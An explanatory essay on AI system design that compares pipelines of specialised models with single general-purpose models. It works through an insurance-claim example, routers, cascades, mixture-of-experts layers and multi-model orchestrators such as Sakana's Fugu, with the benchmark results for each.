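# Specialised models in one pipeline or a single general-purpose model: control, auditability and the drift toward expert systems

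## One model or several: the terms and a worked case

An AI model is a program that learns its behaviour from training data, whereas ordinary software follows instructions that a programmer wrote. Most AI products combine the two. Ordinary software collects the request, fetches documents and stores results, while one or more models do the parts that nobody knows how to write as instructions. A company can give all of the model's work to one capable model or divide it among several narrower ones. The choice affects how much the product costs to run, how much of its working anyone can inspect, and what else breaks when one part changes.

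A sub-task is a part of a larger job that someone can state, do and check separately. A general-purpose model handles many kinds of task, including kinds its users did not plan for. The EU's AI Act has a similar definition, which requires "significant generality" and competence at "a wide range of distinct tasks", as quoted in *General-purpose AI models*, a guidance page from the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator. A specialised model is one that its developers trained or tuned for one kind of sub-task, such as reading documents or writing code. By these definitions, tuning can turn a general-purpose model into a specialised one. *Advanced Applications of Generative AI in Actuarial Science* (2025) tuned GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, on labelled photographs of damaged cars until it classified them about as well as conventional image models.

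A pipeline is a group of models and ordinary programs, called components, that each do part of a job and pass their results on. The interface between two components is the agreed form in which one passes its result to the next, such as a table with fixed columns or a paragraph of English. A controller is the program or model that decides which sub-tasks to run, in what order, and which component runs each one. The run record is the stored inputs, outputs and decisions of every component for one request.

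### A car-damage claim in four parts

In an imaginary insurance claim, a driver reverses into a bollard and sends the insurer five photographs and two sentences about what happened. The insurer's pipeline divides the work as follows.

| Sub-task | Component | Receives | Passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the damage | Vision model | Photographs | List of damaged parts, with place and severity |
| Find the policy clauses | Embedding model and a search program | Damage list, policy | The clauses closest in meaning |
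| Compute the payout | Coding model | Damage list, clauses, repair prices | A sum, and the program that produced it |
| Write to the driver | Language model | Damage list, clauses, sum | A letter |

The vision model lists a dented rear door, a scraped bumper, a cracked tail lamp and a patch of rust along the sill. The embedding model then has to connect those words with a policy that may never use them. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text or an image, and the model gives similar items similar lists. The insurer computes an embedding for every clause in advance. When the claim arrives, the model computes one for each line of the damage list, and an ordinary program compares it with those of the clauses, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them: cos(q, c) = (q · c) / (‖q‖ ‖c‖), where q is the embedding of the damage and c that of the clause. A higher value means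 a closer match. For the rust, the search returns a clause excluding gradual deterioration. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) explains that some models place images and text in one numerical space, so that a program can compare a photograph with a sentence directly.

The coding model writes and runs a short program. It leaves out the rust, adds €900 for the door, €400 for the bumper and €250 for the lamp, and subtracts the €300 excess that the driver has agreed to bear. The payout is €1,250. An insurer has reason to prefer a program to a figure that a model generates while writing prose, because an auditor can read the program and run it again. Timothy Wieneke, who runs a property-claims firm, told Jergler (2026) in *What Do AI Damage Estimates Bring to the Claims Table?* that the right prompts could halve or triple an AI estimate for the same scope of work.

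Working systems already look much like this. *Grounding Agentic VLMs with Dedicated Segmentation for Fine-Grained Vehicle Damage Assessment* (Hogale, Pai and Ravi, 2026) describes a seven-step pipeline for car claims. A segmentation model first marks the pixels that show damage. Ordinary code estimates the cost and looks up cover, and a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, writes the letter and the reports. The insurer Allianz has used a divided system in Australia since July 2025 for claims on food that spoils in power cuts. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes seven agents, including a planner and others that check cover, weather and signs of fraud, with a human making the payment decision. Allianz reports that the system cut processing and settlement time by 80%, and it is exploring the same design for simple car claims. A pipeline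 with seven agents doesn't need seven models, because one general-purpose model can fill every role under different instructions.

### The same claim given to one model

The insurer could instead give the photographs, the full policy and the price list to a single general-purpose model and ask for a payout and a letter. The model would examine the photographs, read the whole policy if it is short enough, write and run its own calculation, and draft the letter. It may well go through the same four sub-tasks, but without the interfaces between them. The damage list would exist only if the model wrote one, and the insurer could not replace the part that looks at photographs while leaving the rest alone.

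In return, the insurer gets a model that can go back to the photographs before it writes the letter if the clause on gradual deterioration raises a doubt about the sill. In the pipeline, the component that writes the letter receives only the vision model's list of damage, not the photographs. Any damage missing from that list stays missing until a mechanic takes the car apart. The insurer may then take five or six days to get back to the repair shop, Mark Garrett of the survey firm J.D. Power told Jergler.

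Hogale and colleagues tested part of this comparison. They had a vision-language model write damage reports on 100 photographs, and counted a report as wrong if it claimed damage of a type or in a place that human-drawn outlines did not support. The model got 78% of reports wrong when it had only the photograph, and 31% when it also had the damaged areas marked on the image and a structured summary. The markings came from the human outlines, so the 31% shows what a nearly faultless specialist could contribute. They report that their own segmentation model overlapped the true damage by more than half in only 4% of instances. The general model was also small, at 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), so the test is weak evidence of how a leading general-purpose model would do without help.

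### Who decides the next step

A model alone only turns input into output. To open files or run a calculation, it needs a harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and limits. In *What makes a harness a harness*, De Macedo (2026) names four necessary parts for a model that acts as an agent: a loop in which the model reasons, acts and observes the result; an interface to tools; a way to manage what enters the model's limited working text; and at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions. A spending limit would count as such a control if ordinary code enforced it, but not if the model were only instructed to stay under it.

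In a harness, a single general-purpose model with tools directs its own work. It chooses whether to zoom in on a photograph or consult the price list, and stops when it judges the claim finished or reaches a limit. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* recommends this arrangement for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps, but warns of higher costs and compounding errors.

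In a fixed pipeline, the controller is ordinary code. Photographs go to the vision model, then the list goes to the search, and so on in the same order for every claim, with checks between steps if an engineer has written them. Anthropic recommends fixed pipelines for well-defined tasks, where they are predictable and consistent. Their weakness is cases nobody foresaw. If a photograph shows two damaged cars and nobody has written a branch for that, the pipeline carries on as if there were one.

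A model-directed pipeline keeps the separate, specialised components but uses a model as the controller. That model processes the claim, splits it into sub-tasks, delegates them and combines the answers. If a claim involves two cars, it could have the vision model produce a list for each. The insurer can no longer be certain that every claim follows the same path.

Any controller may include a router, the part that picks a model for a given request or sub-task. An insurer's router might send a chipped windscreen to a small, cheap model and a three-car collision to a large one. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares routers with three baselines to judge whether they are worth using. The lowest is a router that picks a model at random for each question. The second is the best single model, the one in the pool with the highest average score. The third is the oracle, an imaginary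 router that always picks a model that succeeds, if any does, and so sets the upper limit of routing. If two models answer the same ten questions, model A might get seven right and model B six, including four that A also gets right. The best single model then scores 7. The oracle scores 9, because there is only one question that neither model gets right. A real router can score anywhere from 4 to 9, so adding one can make the product worse than model A alone.

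### Experts inside one network

Many large models are called "mixture of experts" models. Their experts are blocks of parameters inside a single network, not separate models in a pipeline. Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes through a stack of layers. In a mixture-of-experts layer, as described in *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026), a small learned component (confusingly, also called a router) gives every expert a score for the current token. The layer runs only the few experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, weighted by score: y = Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x), where x is the token's representation, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ(x) is its weight. A layer typically has between 8 and 128 experts. The purpose is to save computation, since such networks can use as little as 2 to 15% of their parameters on any one input.

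The model selects experts again for every token in every such layer, so one sentence of the insurer's letter passes through many combinations of experts. Experts don't usually specialise in a field that an operator would recognise. Lasy and colleagues took the 20 text features that best predicted when a given expert would run and grouped them by meaning. If an expert had a single subject, all 20 would fall into one group. In OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, they fell into 11.3 groups on average, compared with about 16.6 for a random assignment. Some experts do have very narrow jobs. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) gives the example of closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language.

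Researchers still dispute how far experts specialise. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied individual neurons within experts. The most important neurons overlapped by 58 to 74% between two samples of text from the same domain, such as medicine or code, and by 15 to 24% between samples from different domains. Those neurons are in experts that are used across several domains, but more in some than in others, which explains much of the disagreement between earlier studies.

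The outcome of that dispute matters little to an operator, because in the standard design developers train all the experts and the internal router together, and the insurer cannot choose the "car-damage expert", test it alone or swap it for a better one. A standard mixture-of-experts model therefore counts as one model. Some research designs come closer to separable parts. *FlexOlmo* (2025) trains each expert independently on its own dataset and merges them afterwards, and *EMO* (2026) makes all the tokens of a document share one subset of experts, so groups of experts come to specialise by domain.

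### The case for dividing and the case against

In early 2024, when the strongest general-purpose models were far weaker than today's, Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues argued for systems of many parts in *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, a post on the blog of Berkeley's AI research laboratory. They gave four reasons. First, engineering can improve some tasks more cheaply than further training can. In their hypothetical example, tripling a model's training budget raises its success on programming problems from 30% to 35%, while sampling many answers from the existing model and testing each might reach 80%. Second, a model's knowledge is limited to its training data, so other components have to fetch this week's repair prices or keep one customer's files from another. Third, developers can control a system more tightly than a model, by filtering its outputs or checking its facts.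 Fourth, each model comes with one level of quality and one price, so a product that needs a different balance has to combine models or call them differently.

These are good reasons for putting software around a model, but most are weaker reasons for using several specialised models. Zaharia and colleagues defined a compound system broadly enough to include one model that calls a search engine, and their examples include ChatGPT with its browser and code tool. A single general-purpose model in a harness can fetch fresh prices, and ordinary code can filter what it writes. Of these reasons, cost most clearly favours a pool of different models. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic, 2026) measured the savings in three test systems, for object detection, question answering and mathematics. The divided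 designs cut cost by up to 71% and delay by up to 60%, but lost some accuracy, coming within 2.5 to 4 percentage points of the single model.

The opposing argument, in Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), is older and broader. Looking back over 70 years of AI research, Sutton argues that researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first but later stops helping and even hinders progress. The breakthrough, he says, then comes from a general method, search or learning, that can use far more computing power. In chess, a program based on massive search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same pattern appeared in Go some twenty years later, and Sutton describes similar histories in speech recognition and computer vision.

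The lesson applies to the claim because the four-part division is itself built-in human knowledge. Somebody decided that damage should be recorded as a list of parts and that the photographs aren't needed after the first step. A sufficiently capable general-purpose model might find a better method that the pipeline would rule out. However, Sutton grants that built-in knowledge "always helps in the short term", which matters to an insurer buying software for next year. The pipeline also contains contract terms, such as the €300 excess, which are not theories about how to solve the problem and which learning cannot improve. The two positions are less opposed than they look, because sampling many programs and testing each one is a form of search. Finding out whether stronger models make the stages redundant in practice requires measurement.

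The purest form of hand-built structure was the expert system, a program that reaches decisions by applying if-then rules taken from human experts. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, a 1984 account of a program that advised doctors, describes two main parts: a knowledge base, often called a rule base because it holds the rules, and an inference engine, which chains the rules together, forwards from the known facts or backwards from the question. The rule "If the damage is rust, then exclude it" could equally be an entry in such a rule base or a line in the controller of the insurer's pipeline.

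## How a task is divided and each part assigned to a model

In the insurer's pipeline, an engineer decided in advance what the sub-tasks were and which model would do each one. A controller that takes requests nobody planned for has to make these decisions for each request. It splits the request into sub-tasks, chooses a model for each, runs the models in a workable order and combines the results.

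### From HuggingGPT to Perplexity Computer

Shen, Song and colleagues built an early system of this kind, HuggingGPT, in 2023. It used ChatGPT as the controller and drew its models from Hugging Face, a public model library. In one of their examples, a user asked for a picture of a girl reading a book in the same pose as the boy in a given photograph, then a spoken description of the new picture. ChatGPT first wrote a plan that gave each sub-task a type, a number, its inputs and the numbers of any sub-tasks it depended on. In this case, the system had to extract the boy's pose before drawing the girl, and caption the new picture before producing speech.

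For each sub-task, ordinary code looked up the library's models of the matching type, kept the most downloaded ones and put their descriptions into ChatGPT's prompt. ChatGPT then picked one. The system ran the chosen models, in parallel where the plan allowed, and passed the files they produced to later models as inputs. Finally, ChatGPT received the plan and all the outputs and wrote the reply. The weak point was the choice of model, which depended on popularity and developers' descriptions of their own models, not on how well each model had done similar work.

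Perplexity, a search company, launched a commercial product on the same pattern, Perplexity Computer, in February 2026. It coordinated 19 models at launch, according to VentureBeat. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 handled planning and coding. Google's Gemini handled deep research, and two other Google models made images and video. xAI's Grok handled small jobs where speed mattered, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 handled long documents and broad web searches. Users can also assign sub-tasks to models by hand. Sub-tasks can run in parallel. In an example from Techzine's *Perplexity Computer assigns tasks to AI agents*, one sub-agent drafts a document while another collects the data for it. If Computer runs into a problem, it creates more sub-agents to solve it.

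Perplexity defends the design by arguing that models are specialising. In January 2025, two models handled more than 90% of the tasks that its business customers ran. By December, no model handled more than 25%. But Perplexity's executives told reporters that the shift came partly from improvements to the company's own routing. The figures show that Perplexity spread the work more widely across models, but not whether customers got better answers as a result.

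A sub-task can be assigned according to where a model runs, as well as its skill and price. In September 2026 Perplexity introduced a hybrid mode that combines models on the user's computer with larger ones in the cloud. *Perplexity Computer's Local-First Approach to Agents* (Voorhees, 2026) reports that a local-first mode followed in October. This mode keeps the model and the agent on the user's Mac and sends data to the cloud only with the user's approval.

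### Why coding agents use several models

Coding agents, which use a model to direct the editing and testing of software, give a broader view of current practice because the source code of many is public. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) examines the code of 13 of them. Two, mini-swe-agent and Agentless, use one model throughout. A third, OpenHands, includes code for routing but uses a single model by default. Rombaut counts the other ten as using several models.

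Aider, Prometheus and Gemini CLI divide work among models mainly to reduce cost. Aider uses a cheaper model to summarise conversations and write commit messages, the short notes that describe each change. Prometheus fixes the model for every step. An advanced model analyses the bug, edits the code and selects among candidate repairs, while a basic model retrieves files and runs tests. Gemini CLI has the most elaborate arrangement, trying up to seven routing methods in turn until one selects a model. One of these methods can be a small model on the user's machine, which avoids paying for a call just to choose a model.

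Other reasons for using more than one model are rarer. SWE-agent and AutoCodeRover can switch to a different model when they retry a failed task. Moatless Tools can use one model to propose actions and another to score them. Codex CLI uses a separate model to rate how risky an action is, which is the only case Rombaut found of developers adding a model for safety.

The agents in Rombaut's survey mostly assign models by how demanding a step is, and less often by its subject. They typically pair a strong general-purpose model with a cheap one. Rombaut deliberately did not measure performance, and left out closed products such as Claude Code and Cursor, so the survey is evidence of what developers build but not of whether assigning models this way improves performance.

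### The arithmetic of choosing a model

Most routers that consider cost follow some version of one rule. For a request x, choose the model m that maximises

q̂(x, m) − λ · c(x, m)

where q̂ is the predicted quality of the model's answer, c is its cost, and λ is the amount of quality the operator would give up to save one unit of money. Suppose a small model has a 90% chance of reading a repair invoice correctly and costs 1 cent, while a large one has a 95% chance and costs 10 cents. The large model adds 0.05 of quality for 9 cents. The rule therefore picks it only if a correct reading is worth more than 9 / 0.05 = 180 cents to the insurer. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, write the rule as (1 − λ)·p̂ − λ·c̃, where p̂ is the predicted chance of a correct answer and c̃ the cost on a common scale. In that form, λ = 0 means that only accuracy counts and λ = 1 that only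 cost does.

The operator can look up prices, but has to estimate q̂ before any model has answered. A bad estimate is especially expensive when the pool consists of specialists. Let r be the share of requests that the router sends to the right specialist, s the specialist's accuracy inside its field, o its accuracy outside it, and g the accuracy of a general-purpose model on everything. The specialists win when

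r·s + (1 − r)·o > g, which rearranges to r > (g − o) / (s − o).

With s = 0.92, o = 0.60 and g = 0.88, the router must send more than 0.28 / 0.32 = 87.5% of requests to the right model for the pipeline to beat the general-purpose model. Perfect routing would gain only 4 points, and each misrouted request loses 28, which cancels the gain from seven correctly routed ones.

The threshold is lower if the specialists are cheaper. If their lower price is worth as much to the operator as two points of accuracy, the numerator falls to 0.26 and the router needs to be right only 81% of the time. An operator can also keep the general-purpose model in the pool and call a specialist only when the router's confidence in the field is above 87.5%. A mediocre router then does little harm, provided its stated confidence is accurate. The formula treats all routing mistakes alike, but in practice a router is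 likely to confuse neighbouring fields more often than distant ones, and a specialist may do better than o on a request that is nearly in its field.

A different approach avoids prediction altogether: try the cheap model first, check its answer, and call the expensive model only if the answer fails the check. Engineers call this a cascade. If the cheap model costs c₁, the check v and the expensive model c₂, and the check accepts a share a of the answers, the average cost is c₁ + v + (1 − a)·c₂. This is less than c₂ when

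a > (c₁ + v) / c₂.

If the cheap model and the check each cost 1 cent per answer and the expensive model costs 10 cents, the cascade saves money when the check accepts more than a fifth of the cheap model's answers.

Quality depends on the check. Suppose the cheap model is right 70% of the time, and the check accepts 90% of its correct answers and 20% of its wrong ones. The check then accepts 69% of all answers, and the average cost falls to 5.1 cents. But in 6% of requests, the check accepts a wrong answer and the request never reaches the expensive model. Cascades therefore suit work with a reliable and inexpensive test, such as a program that has to return known results, much better than they suit the insurer's letter to the driver.

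### How routers compare with one good model

Measurement can show whether a router predicts quality well enough. LLMRouterBench, by Li and colleagues, compares ten routers using about 400,000 answers from 33 models on 21 datasets. It compares them on accuracy alone in a pool of 20 small models, each with about 7 billion parameters. In a separate pool of 13 flagship models, which differ widely in ability and price, it tests the trade-off between accuracy and cost.

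Different models led in different fields, so a router could gain by choosing between them. Yet the leading routers scored almost the same as one another. In the flagship pool, several recent methods, including the commercial service OpenRouter, neither beat the best single model nor reliably matched it for less money. In the small pool, routers did worst on questions where the choice of model mattered most. Two of the leading routers scored only 24.6% and 23.2% on the 410 test questions that were each answered correctly by at most three models.

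Lu and colleagues found the same pattern with more methods. They tested 21 routing methods on five benchmarks, using six embedding models to represent the questions. The top five methods differed by 0.22 percentage points on average, while the best configurations remained 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle. One of the simplest methods, which finds the most similar past questions and picks the model that did best on them, was at or near the top on every benchmark.

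Lu and colleagues suggest that routers mostly learn which models are strong on average, and much less about which will succeed on a particular question. That works on easy questions, where nearly any choice is right. They classed a question as hard if no more than about 30% of the pool, or three models in a small pool, could answer it. On four of the benchmarks, hard questions made up 8.5 to 16% of the total but accounted for 53 to 68% of the gap to the oracle. Raising the number of training questions from 23,000 to 302,000, with larger embedding models and fuller tuning, improved eight routers by only 1.24 points on average. They suggest giving the router part of each model's answer along with the question, which would cost more but would show how each model is approaching the problem.

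The gap to the oracle overstates what any router could achieve. If two models each answer half the questions correctly by chance, the oracle scores 75%, because at least one of them is right three times in four. But nothing in a question reveals which one, so no router can do better than 50%. Lu and colleagues checked how much of the gap in their data came from such luck by taking each model's majority result over ten samples. About 93% of the gap remained, so most of it reflects stable differences between models. Even so, a router may not be able to predict those differences from the wording of a question.

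Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, distinguish the gain possible with perfect routing from the gain a router achieves in practice. With eight small models on four tests, they found that an oracle, which always picks the best model for each question, beat the best single model by 9.7 to 30.7 points. The best router that used only the question recovered between 7.5% and 14.4% of that advantage. Each test had only 200 to 300 questions, and after allowing for having picked the best of eleven policies, they could not establish that this router beat the best single model.

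If routers learn little beyond broad strengths, a fixed table assigning a model to each task type might do as well. Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, tested this with 14 current models and 294 questions in Korean, English and Hindi. The questions covered seven task types, including mathematics, coding, extracting fields from documents and calling tools. Lee ran every question twice on each model with identical settings and counted an answer as correct only if it was correct both times. The best single model failed on 29 questions that another model got right, so a router could have helped with those. Choosing one model in advance for each task type recovered 21 of the 29. Choosing by language as well recovered two more, which left only six for a learned router to improve.

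Using the table Lee adopted, the models answered 262 questions correctly for $3.33 a run, while the best single model answered 245 for $7.69. The accuracy gain is less certain than the cost reduction, because Lee chose the models and scored the table on the same questions, with no held-out test. With only 42 questions per task type, the top score among 14 models is bound to be partly luck. Between the two identical runs, 5.37% of the individual scores changed. Five different models ranked as the best single model, depending on the scoring rule and the language. The 57% cost reduction is harder to attribute to luck, because it comes mainly from price differences that would also apply to new questions.

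Each of Lee's task types also came from a single source, so the table may have matched models to datasets more than to kinds of work. Li and colleagues similarly found that their best routers came close to a hindsight rule that gives each whole dataset to one model. A general chatbot would also need a program to recognise the type of each request, whereas a pipeline's controller already has the type of each sub-task because it created the sub-task. For a pipeline, a fixed table, which amounts to a small set of if-then rules, is therefore the cheapest router available, and the published measurements give little reason to expect a learned router to beat it by much.

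### Handing over part of a task

All these tests route whole questions. An agent that spends an hour building a web application does easy and hard work within one request, so using one model for all of it is either wasteful or risky. *Partial Routing* (Arya and Jain, 2026) describes a method, published in November, in which an expensive lead model keeps control and hands selected sub-tasks to a cheaper worker model.

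The guidance for the lead comes from past runs. Both models first complete the same practice tasks alone. A language model then labels every step with a kind of sub-task, such as database design or verification, and another compares the quality of the two models' work on each kind. From these results the method calculates, for each kind of sub-task,

Saving = 1 − (worker's cost / lead's cost)
Risk = ½ · (average drop in quality) + ½ · (worst drop in quality)
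D = δ · Saving − (1 − δ) · Risk

The operator sets δ between 0 and 1, and a higher value favours saving money. Under the guidance, the lead should delegate if D is at least 0.15, keep the work if D is −0.15 or lower, and use its own judgement in between. The lead always handles planning and wrapping up.

Back-end logic, the part of a web application that runs on the server, shows how δ works. The worker was 77% cheaper on it but scored 5.2 out of ten against the lead's 7.1, an average drop of 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the worst drop was 0.40, which makes the risk 0.295. Then D is −0.19 at δ = 0.10, 0.13 at δ = 0.40 and 0.50 at δ = 0.75. The lead would keep the work at the lowest δ, decide case by case at the middle one and delegate at the highest, which matches the instructions Arya and Jain report for this sub-task.

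The method was tested on ten web applications from ViBench, three times each, and on 23 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, twice each. None of these had been used for practice. On ViBench, the lead was GLM 5.2 and the worker was MiniMax M3; on Terminal-Bench, the lead was GPT-6.1 Sol and the worker was GPT-6 Luna.

| Method | ViBench score | Cost per build | Terminal-Bench pass rate | Cost per task |
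|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead by itself | 70.2 | $0.83 | 54.3% | $1.17 |
| Worker by itself | 46.9 | $0.20 | 8.7% | $0.39 |
| Better model for each whole task, chosen in hindsight | 71.0 | $0.79 | 58.7% | $0.84 |
| Lead with a list of sub-tasks, no worker | 68.9 | $0.50 | 58.7% | $0.99 |
| Lead delegating without guidance | 75.6 | $0.59 | 54.3% | $1.07 |
| Lead delegating with guidance, δ = 0.75 | 78.5 | $0.67 | 60.9% | $1.19 |

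Guided delegation had the highest score on both benchmarks. It even beat choosing the better of the two models for each task in hindsight, which is the best a router of whole tasks could do with the same recorded runs. In the condition with no worker model, the lead did everything itself, with the list of sub-tasks in its prompt as a suggested plan. The plan alone cut the lead's cost by 39% on ViBench, with a slightly lower score, and by 16% on Terminal-Bench, with a higher pass rate. Compared with the plan alone, adding the cheap worker made each ViBench build more expensive but raised the score by almost ten points, although the worker scored 46.9 by itself.

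It's not obvious why handing work to a weaker model should help. Each worker starts with a fresh context and a written brief that includes criteria for accepting the result, and both might improve the results whichever model does the work. A trial where the lead model delegates to copies of itself would separate these effects from the effect of mixing models.

The Terminal-Bench differences are also small in absolute terms. Over 46 attempts (23 tasks, each run twice), the pass rates correspond to 25 successes for the lead alone, 27 with the plan and 28 with guided delegation. The gain on ViBench is larger but uneven, and at δ = 0.10 the method scored 65.4, below the lead alone. Results with other models varied too. In a single ViBench run with GPT-6.1 Sol leading GPT-6 Luna, delegation cost 37% as much as Sol alone but scored 5.2 points lower. With a strong lead, the method may therefore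 save money but reduce quality, which is the usual trade-off in routing.

In *AgentRouter* (Paul and Nandy, 2026), a classifier makes the choice instead of the lead. It has 12 million parameters, far fewer than most language models. Before each step, it uses five features to pick one of four price tiers: the type of work, the depth of reasoning the step seems to need, the number of tools, the required output format and how full the model's context is. To train it, Paul and Nandy ran 50,000 steps on all four tiers and labelled each step with the cheapest tier that came within 2% of the strongest tier's quality. Because a cheap model's output becomes the next model's input, they labelled each step as if earlier steps had also gone to the cheapest adequate model.

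On 2,400 new jobs, AgentRouter cut costs by 71.8% compared with using the strongest model for everything, and kept 97.3% of the quality. A cascade cut costs by 44.1% on the same jobs and kept 96.8% of the quality. Only 14.2% of steps needed the strongest model. AgentRouter's saving was largest for document analysis, at 76.4%, and smallest for writing code, at 63.8%, because a quarter of the coding steps needed the strongest model. Of the five features, the type of work mattered most, which fits Lee's result.

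AgentRouter had an advantage in the experiments that it would not have in real use. If the quality of a finished job fell below a threshold, the system reran the failed steps on the strongest model, and it detected such failures by consulting the correct answers. A deployed system would have to rely on another model's judgement. Reruns occurred in fewer than 4% of jobs, so this advantage can explain only part of the result. The age of the models matters more. The strongest was GPT-4o and the weakest a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, both from 2024. The experiment supports the view that most steps in such jobs are easy, but the 71.8% figure depends on prices and abilities that have since changed. The router also works only if somebody can list or estimate the steps beforehand, which rules out the most open-ended work.

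### Controllers that learn to coordinate

The lead model in partial routing receives its guidance as text and is not retrained. The Tokyo company Sakana AI has instead trained models solely to coordinate other models. Its Fugu models, released in June 2026, look like a single model to the user. According to the company's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026), the pool of models they coordinate included Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fugu comes in two versions, which work quite differently. The launch announcement, *Sakana Fugu*, adds that customers of the basic version can exclude particular models from the pool.

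The basic version, Fugu, is a router built on a system called TRINITY. It chooses a worker model at every turn of a conversation or coding session. A language model reads the input, and before it writes anything, a small added component converts the numbers at an early point inside the network into one score per worker. The worker with the best score gets the turn. TRINITY also gave the chosen worker one of several roles, but Sakana dropped this step to save time.

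Fugu's training had two stages. In the first, Sakana ran every worker several times on a large set of questions with known answers, and averaged each worker's results. It then converted the averages into target shares:

p(j) = exp(r̄ⱼ / τ) / Σₖ exp(r̄ₖ / τ)

where r̄ⱼ is the average result of worker j on the question and τ controls how sharply the target favours the best worker. With averages of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 and τ = 0.2, the shares are about 71%, 26% and 4%. Fugu learned to reproduce such shares, so it received credit for choosing a worker that was nearly as good as the best.

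The second stage used whole coding sessions, where the only signal is whether the job succeeded. Sakana used an evolutionary method. It made many slightly altered copies of Fugu's trainable parameters, ran each copy on complete tasks and combined the most successful alterations into the next version. Fugu learned differences between models that single questions don't reveal. Some models plan well but edit files unreliably, while others edit reliably but plan poorly.

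Fugu Ultra builds on the other system, the Conductor, and writes a plan instead of picking a worker. The plan has up to five steps. Each step contains an instruction in ordinary language, the number of the worker that should carry it out, and a list of the earlier results that this worker may see. Such plans can describe a simple chain, several independent attempts with a final judge, or something in between. During training a plan earned 0 if the software could not parse it, 0.5 if it ran but led to a wrong answer, and 1 if the answer was right. For every question Fugu Ultra wrote a group of plans, and training strengthened those with above-average rewards:

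A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

In a group with rewards of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the successful plan gets A = +1.41, the unreadable plan gets −1.41, and the other two get 0.

The list of visible results solves a problem that Sakana calls orchestration collapse. If every worker sees everything, the first to act sets the direction, and the others follow it and add little. In one recorded case, GPT-5.5 built a package server and ran a check that appeared to show it was reachable. Claude Opus 4.8, told to list the risks in that work, found that the check had reached a process left over from an earlier attempt, and GPT-5.5 then repaired the server. Fugu Ultra also varies which model combines the answers. It chose Gemini to reconcile two attempts at an obscure question about a computer game, and GPT-5.5 for a disagreement about a mathematical invariant.

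Sakana's report sets both versions against the three named workers on eleven tests.

| Test | Fugu Ultra | Fugu | Best of the three workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE Bench Pro (software repair) | 73.7 | 59.0 | 69.2 (Opus 4.8) |
| Terminal Bench 2.1 (command line) | 82.1 | 80.2 | 78.2 (GPT-5.5) |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 93.2 | 92.9 | 88.5 (Gemini 3.1) |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (harder programming) | 90.8 | 87.8 | 88.4 (GPT-5.5) |
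| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 50.0 | 47.2 | 49.8 (Opus 4.8) |
| CharXiv Reasoning (charts) | 86.6 | 85.1 | 84.2 (Opus 4.8) |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 95.5 | 95.5 | 94.3 (Gemini 3.1) |
| SciCode (scientific code) | 58.7 | 60.1 | 58.9 (Gemini 3.1) |
| τ³ Banking (customer service) | 20.6 | 21.7 | 20.6 (Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5) |
| Long Context Reasoning | 73.3 | 74.7 | 74.3 (GPT-5.5) |
| MRCRv2 (finding items in long texts) | 93.6 | 86.6 | 94.8 (GPT-5.5) |

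Fugu Ultra beats the best worker on seven of the eleven tests, ties on one and trails on three. On Sakana's own figures, Fugu Ultra averages 74.4 across all eleven and Fugu 71.9, compared with 70.5 for GPT-5.5, the best single model. A fixed table of the kind Lee describes, sending each test to the worker with the highest score on it, would average 72.8. Fugu does slightly worse than this table, mostly because it trails by ten points on software repair and eight on long texts, but the table is drawn up with the test scores already known, an advantage Fugu did not have. Fugu Ultra does better than the table, which suggests that letting models check and correct one another can improve results beyond what choosing between them achieves.

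How much Fugu adds over its worker models is uncertain, because most of the workers' scores come from their developers or from public leaderboards, while Sakana ran Fugu itself. Fugu Ultra's 4.5-point lead on software repair could partly reflect a different harness. On LiveCodeBench Pro, where Sakana ran all the models itself, the lead is 2.4 points. Fugu can also use up to five steps, which gives it more attempts than one model working alone, so some of the advantage may come from the extra computation and not from the mixture of models.

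In Sakana's experiments under equal conditions, Fugu Ultra also did better than the best single model, but by very different margins. In one, every system used the same search procedure to write a program that recovers the reading order of old Japanese letters. On 25 pages annotated by an expert, Fugu Ultra scored 0.776 and the best single model 0.642. In another, the systems spent about 14 hours improving the training of a small language model. Fugu Ultra reached an average error of 0.9774 and the best single model 0.9781. That difference is too small to be meaningful, because each system had three runs and results varied by 0.001 to 0.002 between runs.

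Early users were less impressed with Fugu than its benchmark scores would suggest. The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Fugu orchestrates multiple LLMs to match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos* (2026) collected their reactions. Several praised its code reviews. The researcher Ethan Mollick called Fugu Ultra "incredibly slow" because it took 30 minutes on coding tests he uses regularly. Another user had it build a clone of a simple video game. It took 22 minutes and cost $7.32, while Opus 4.8 took 79 minutes and cost $37.85, but he preferred the Opus version.

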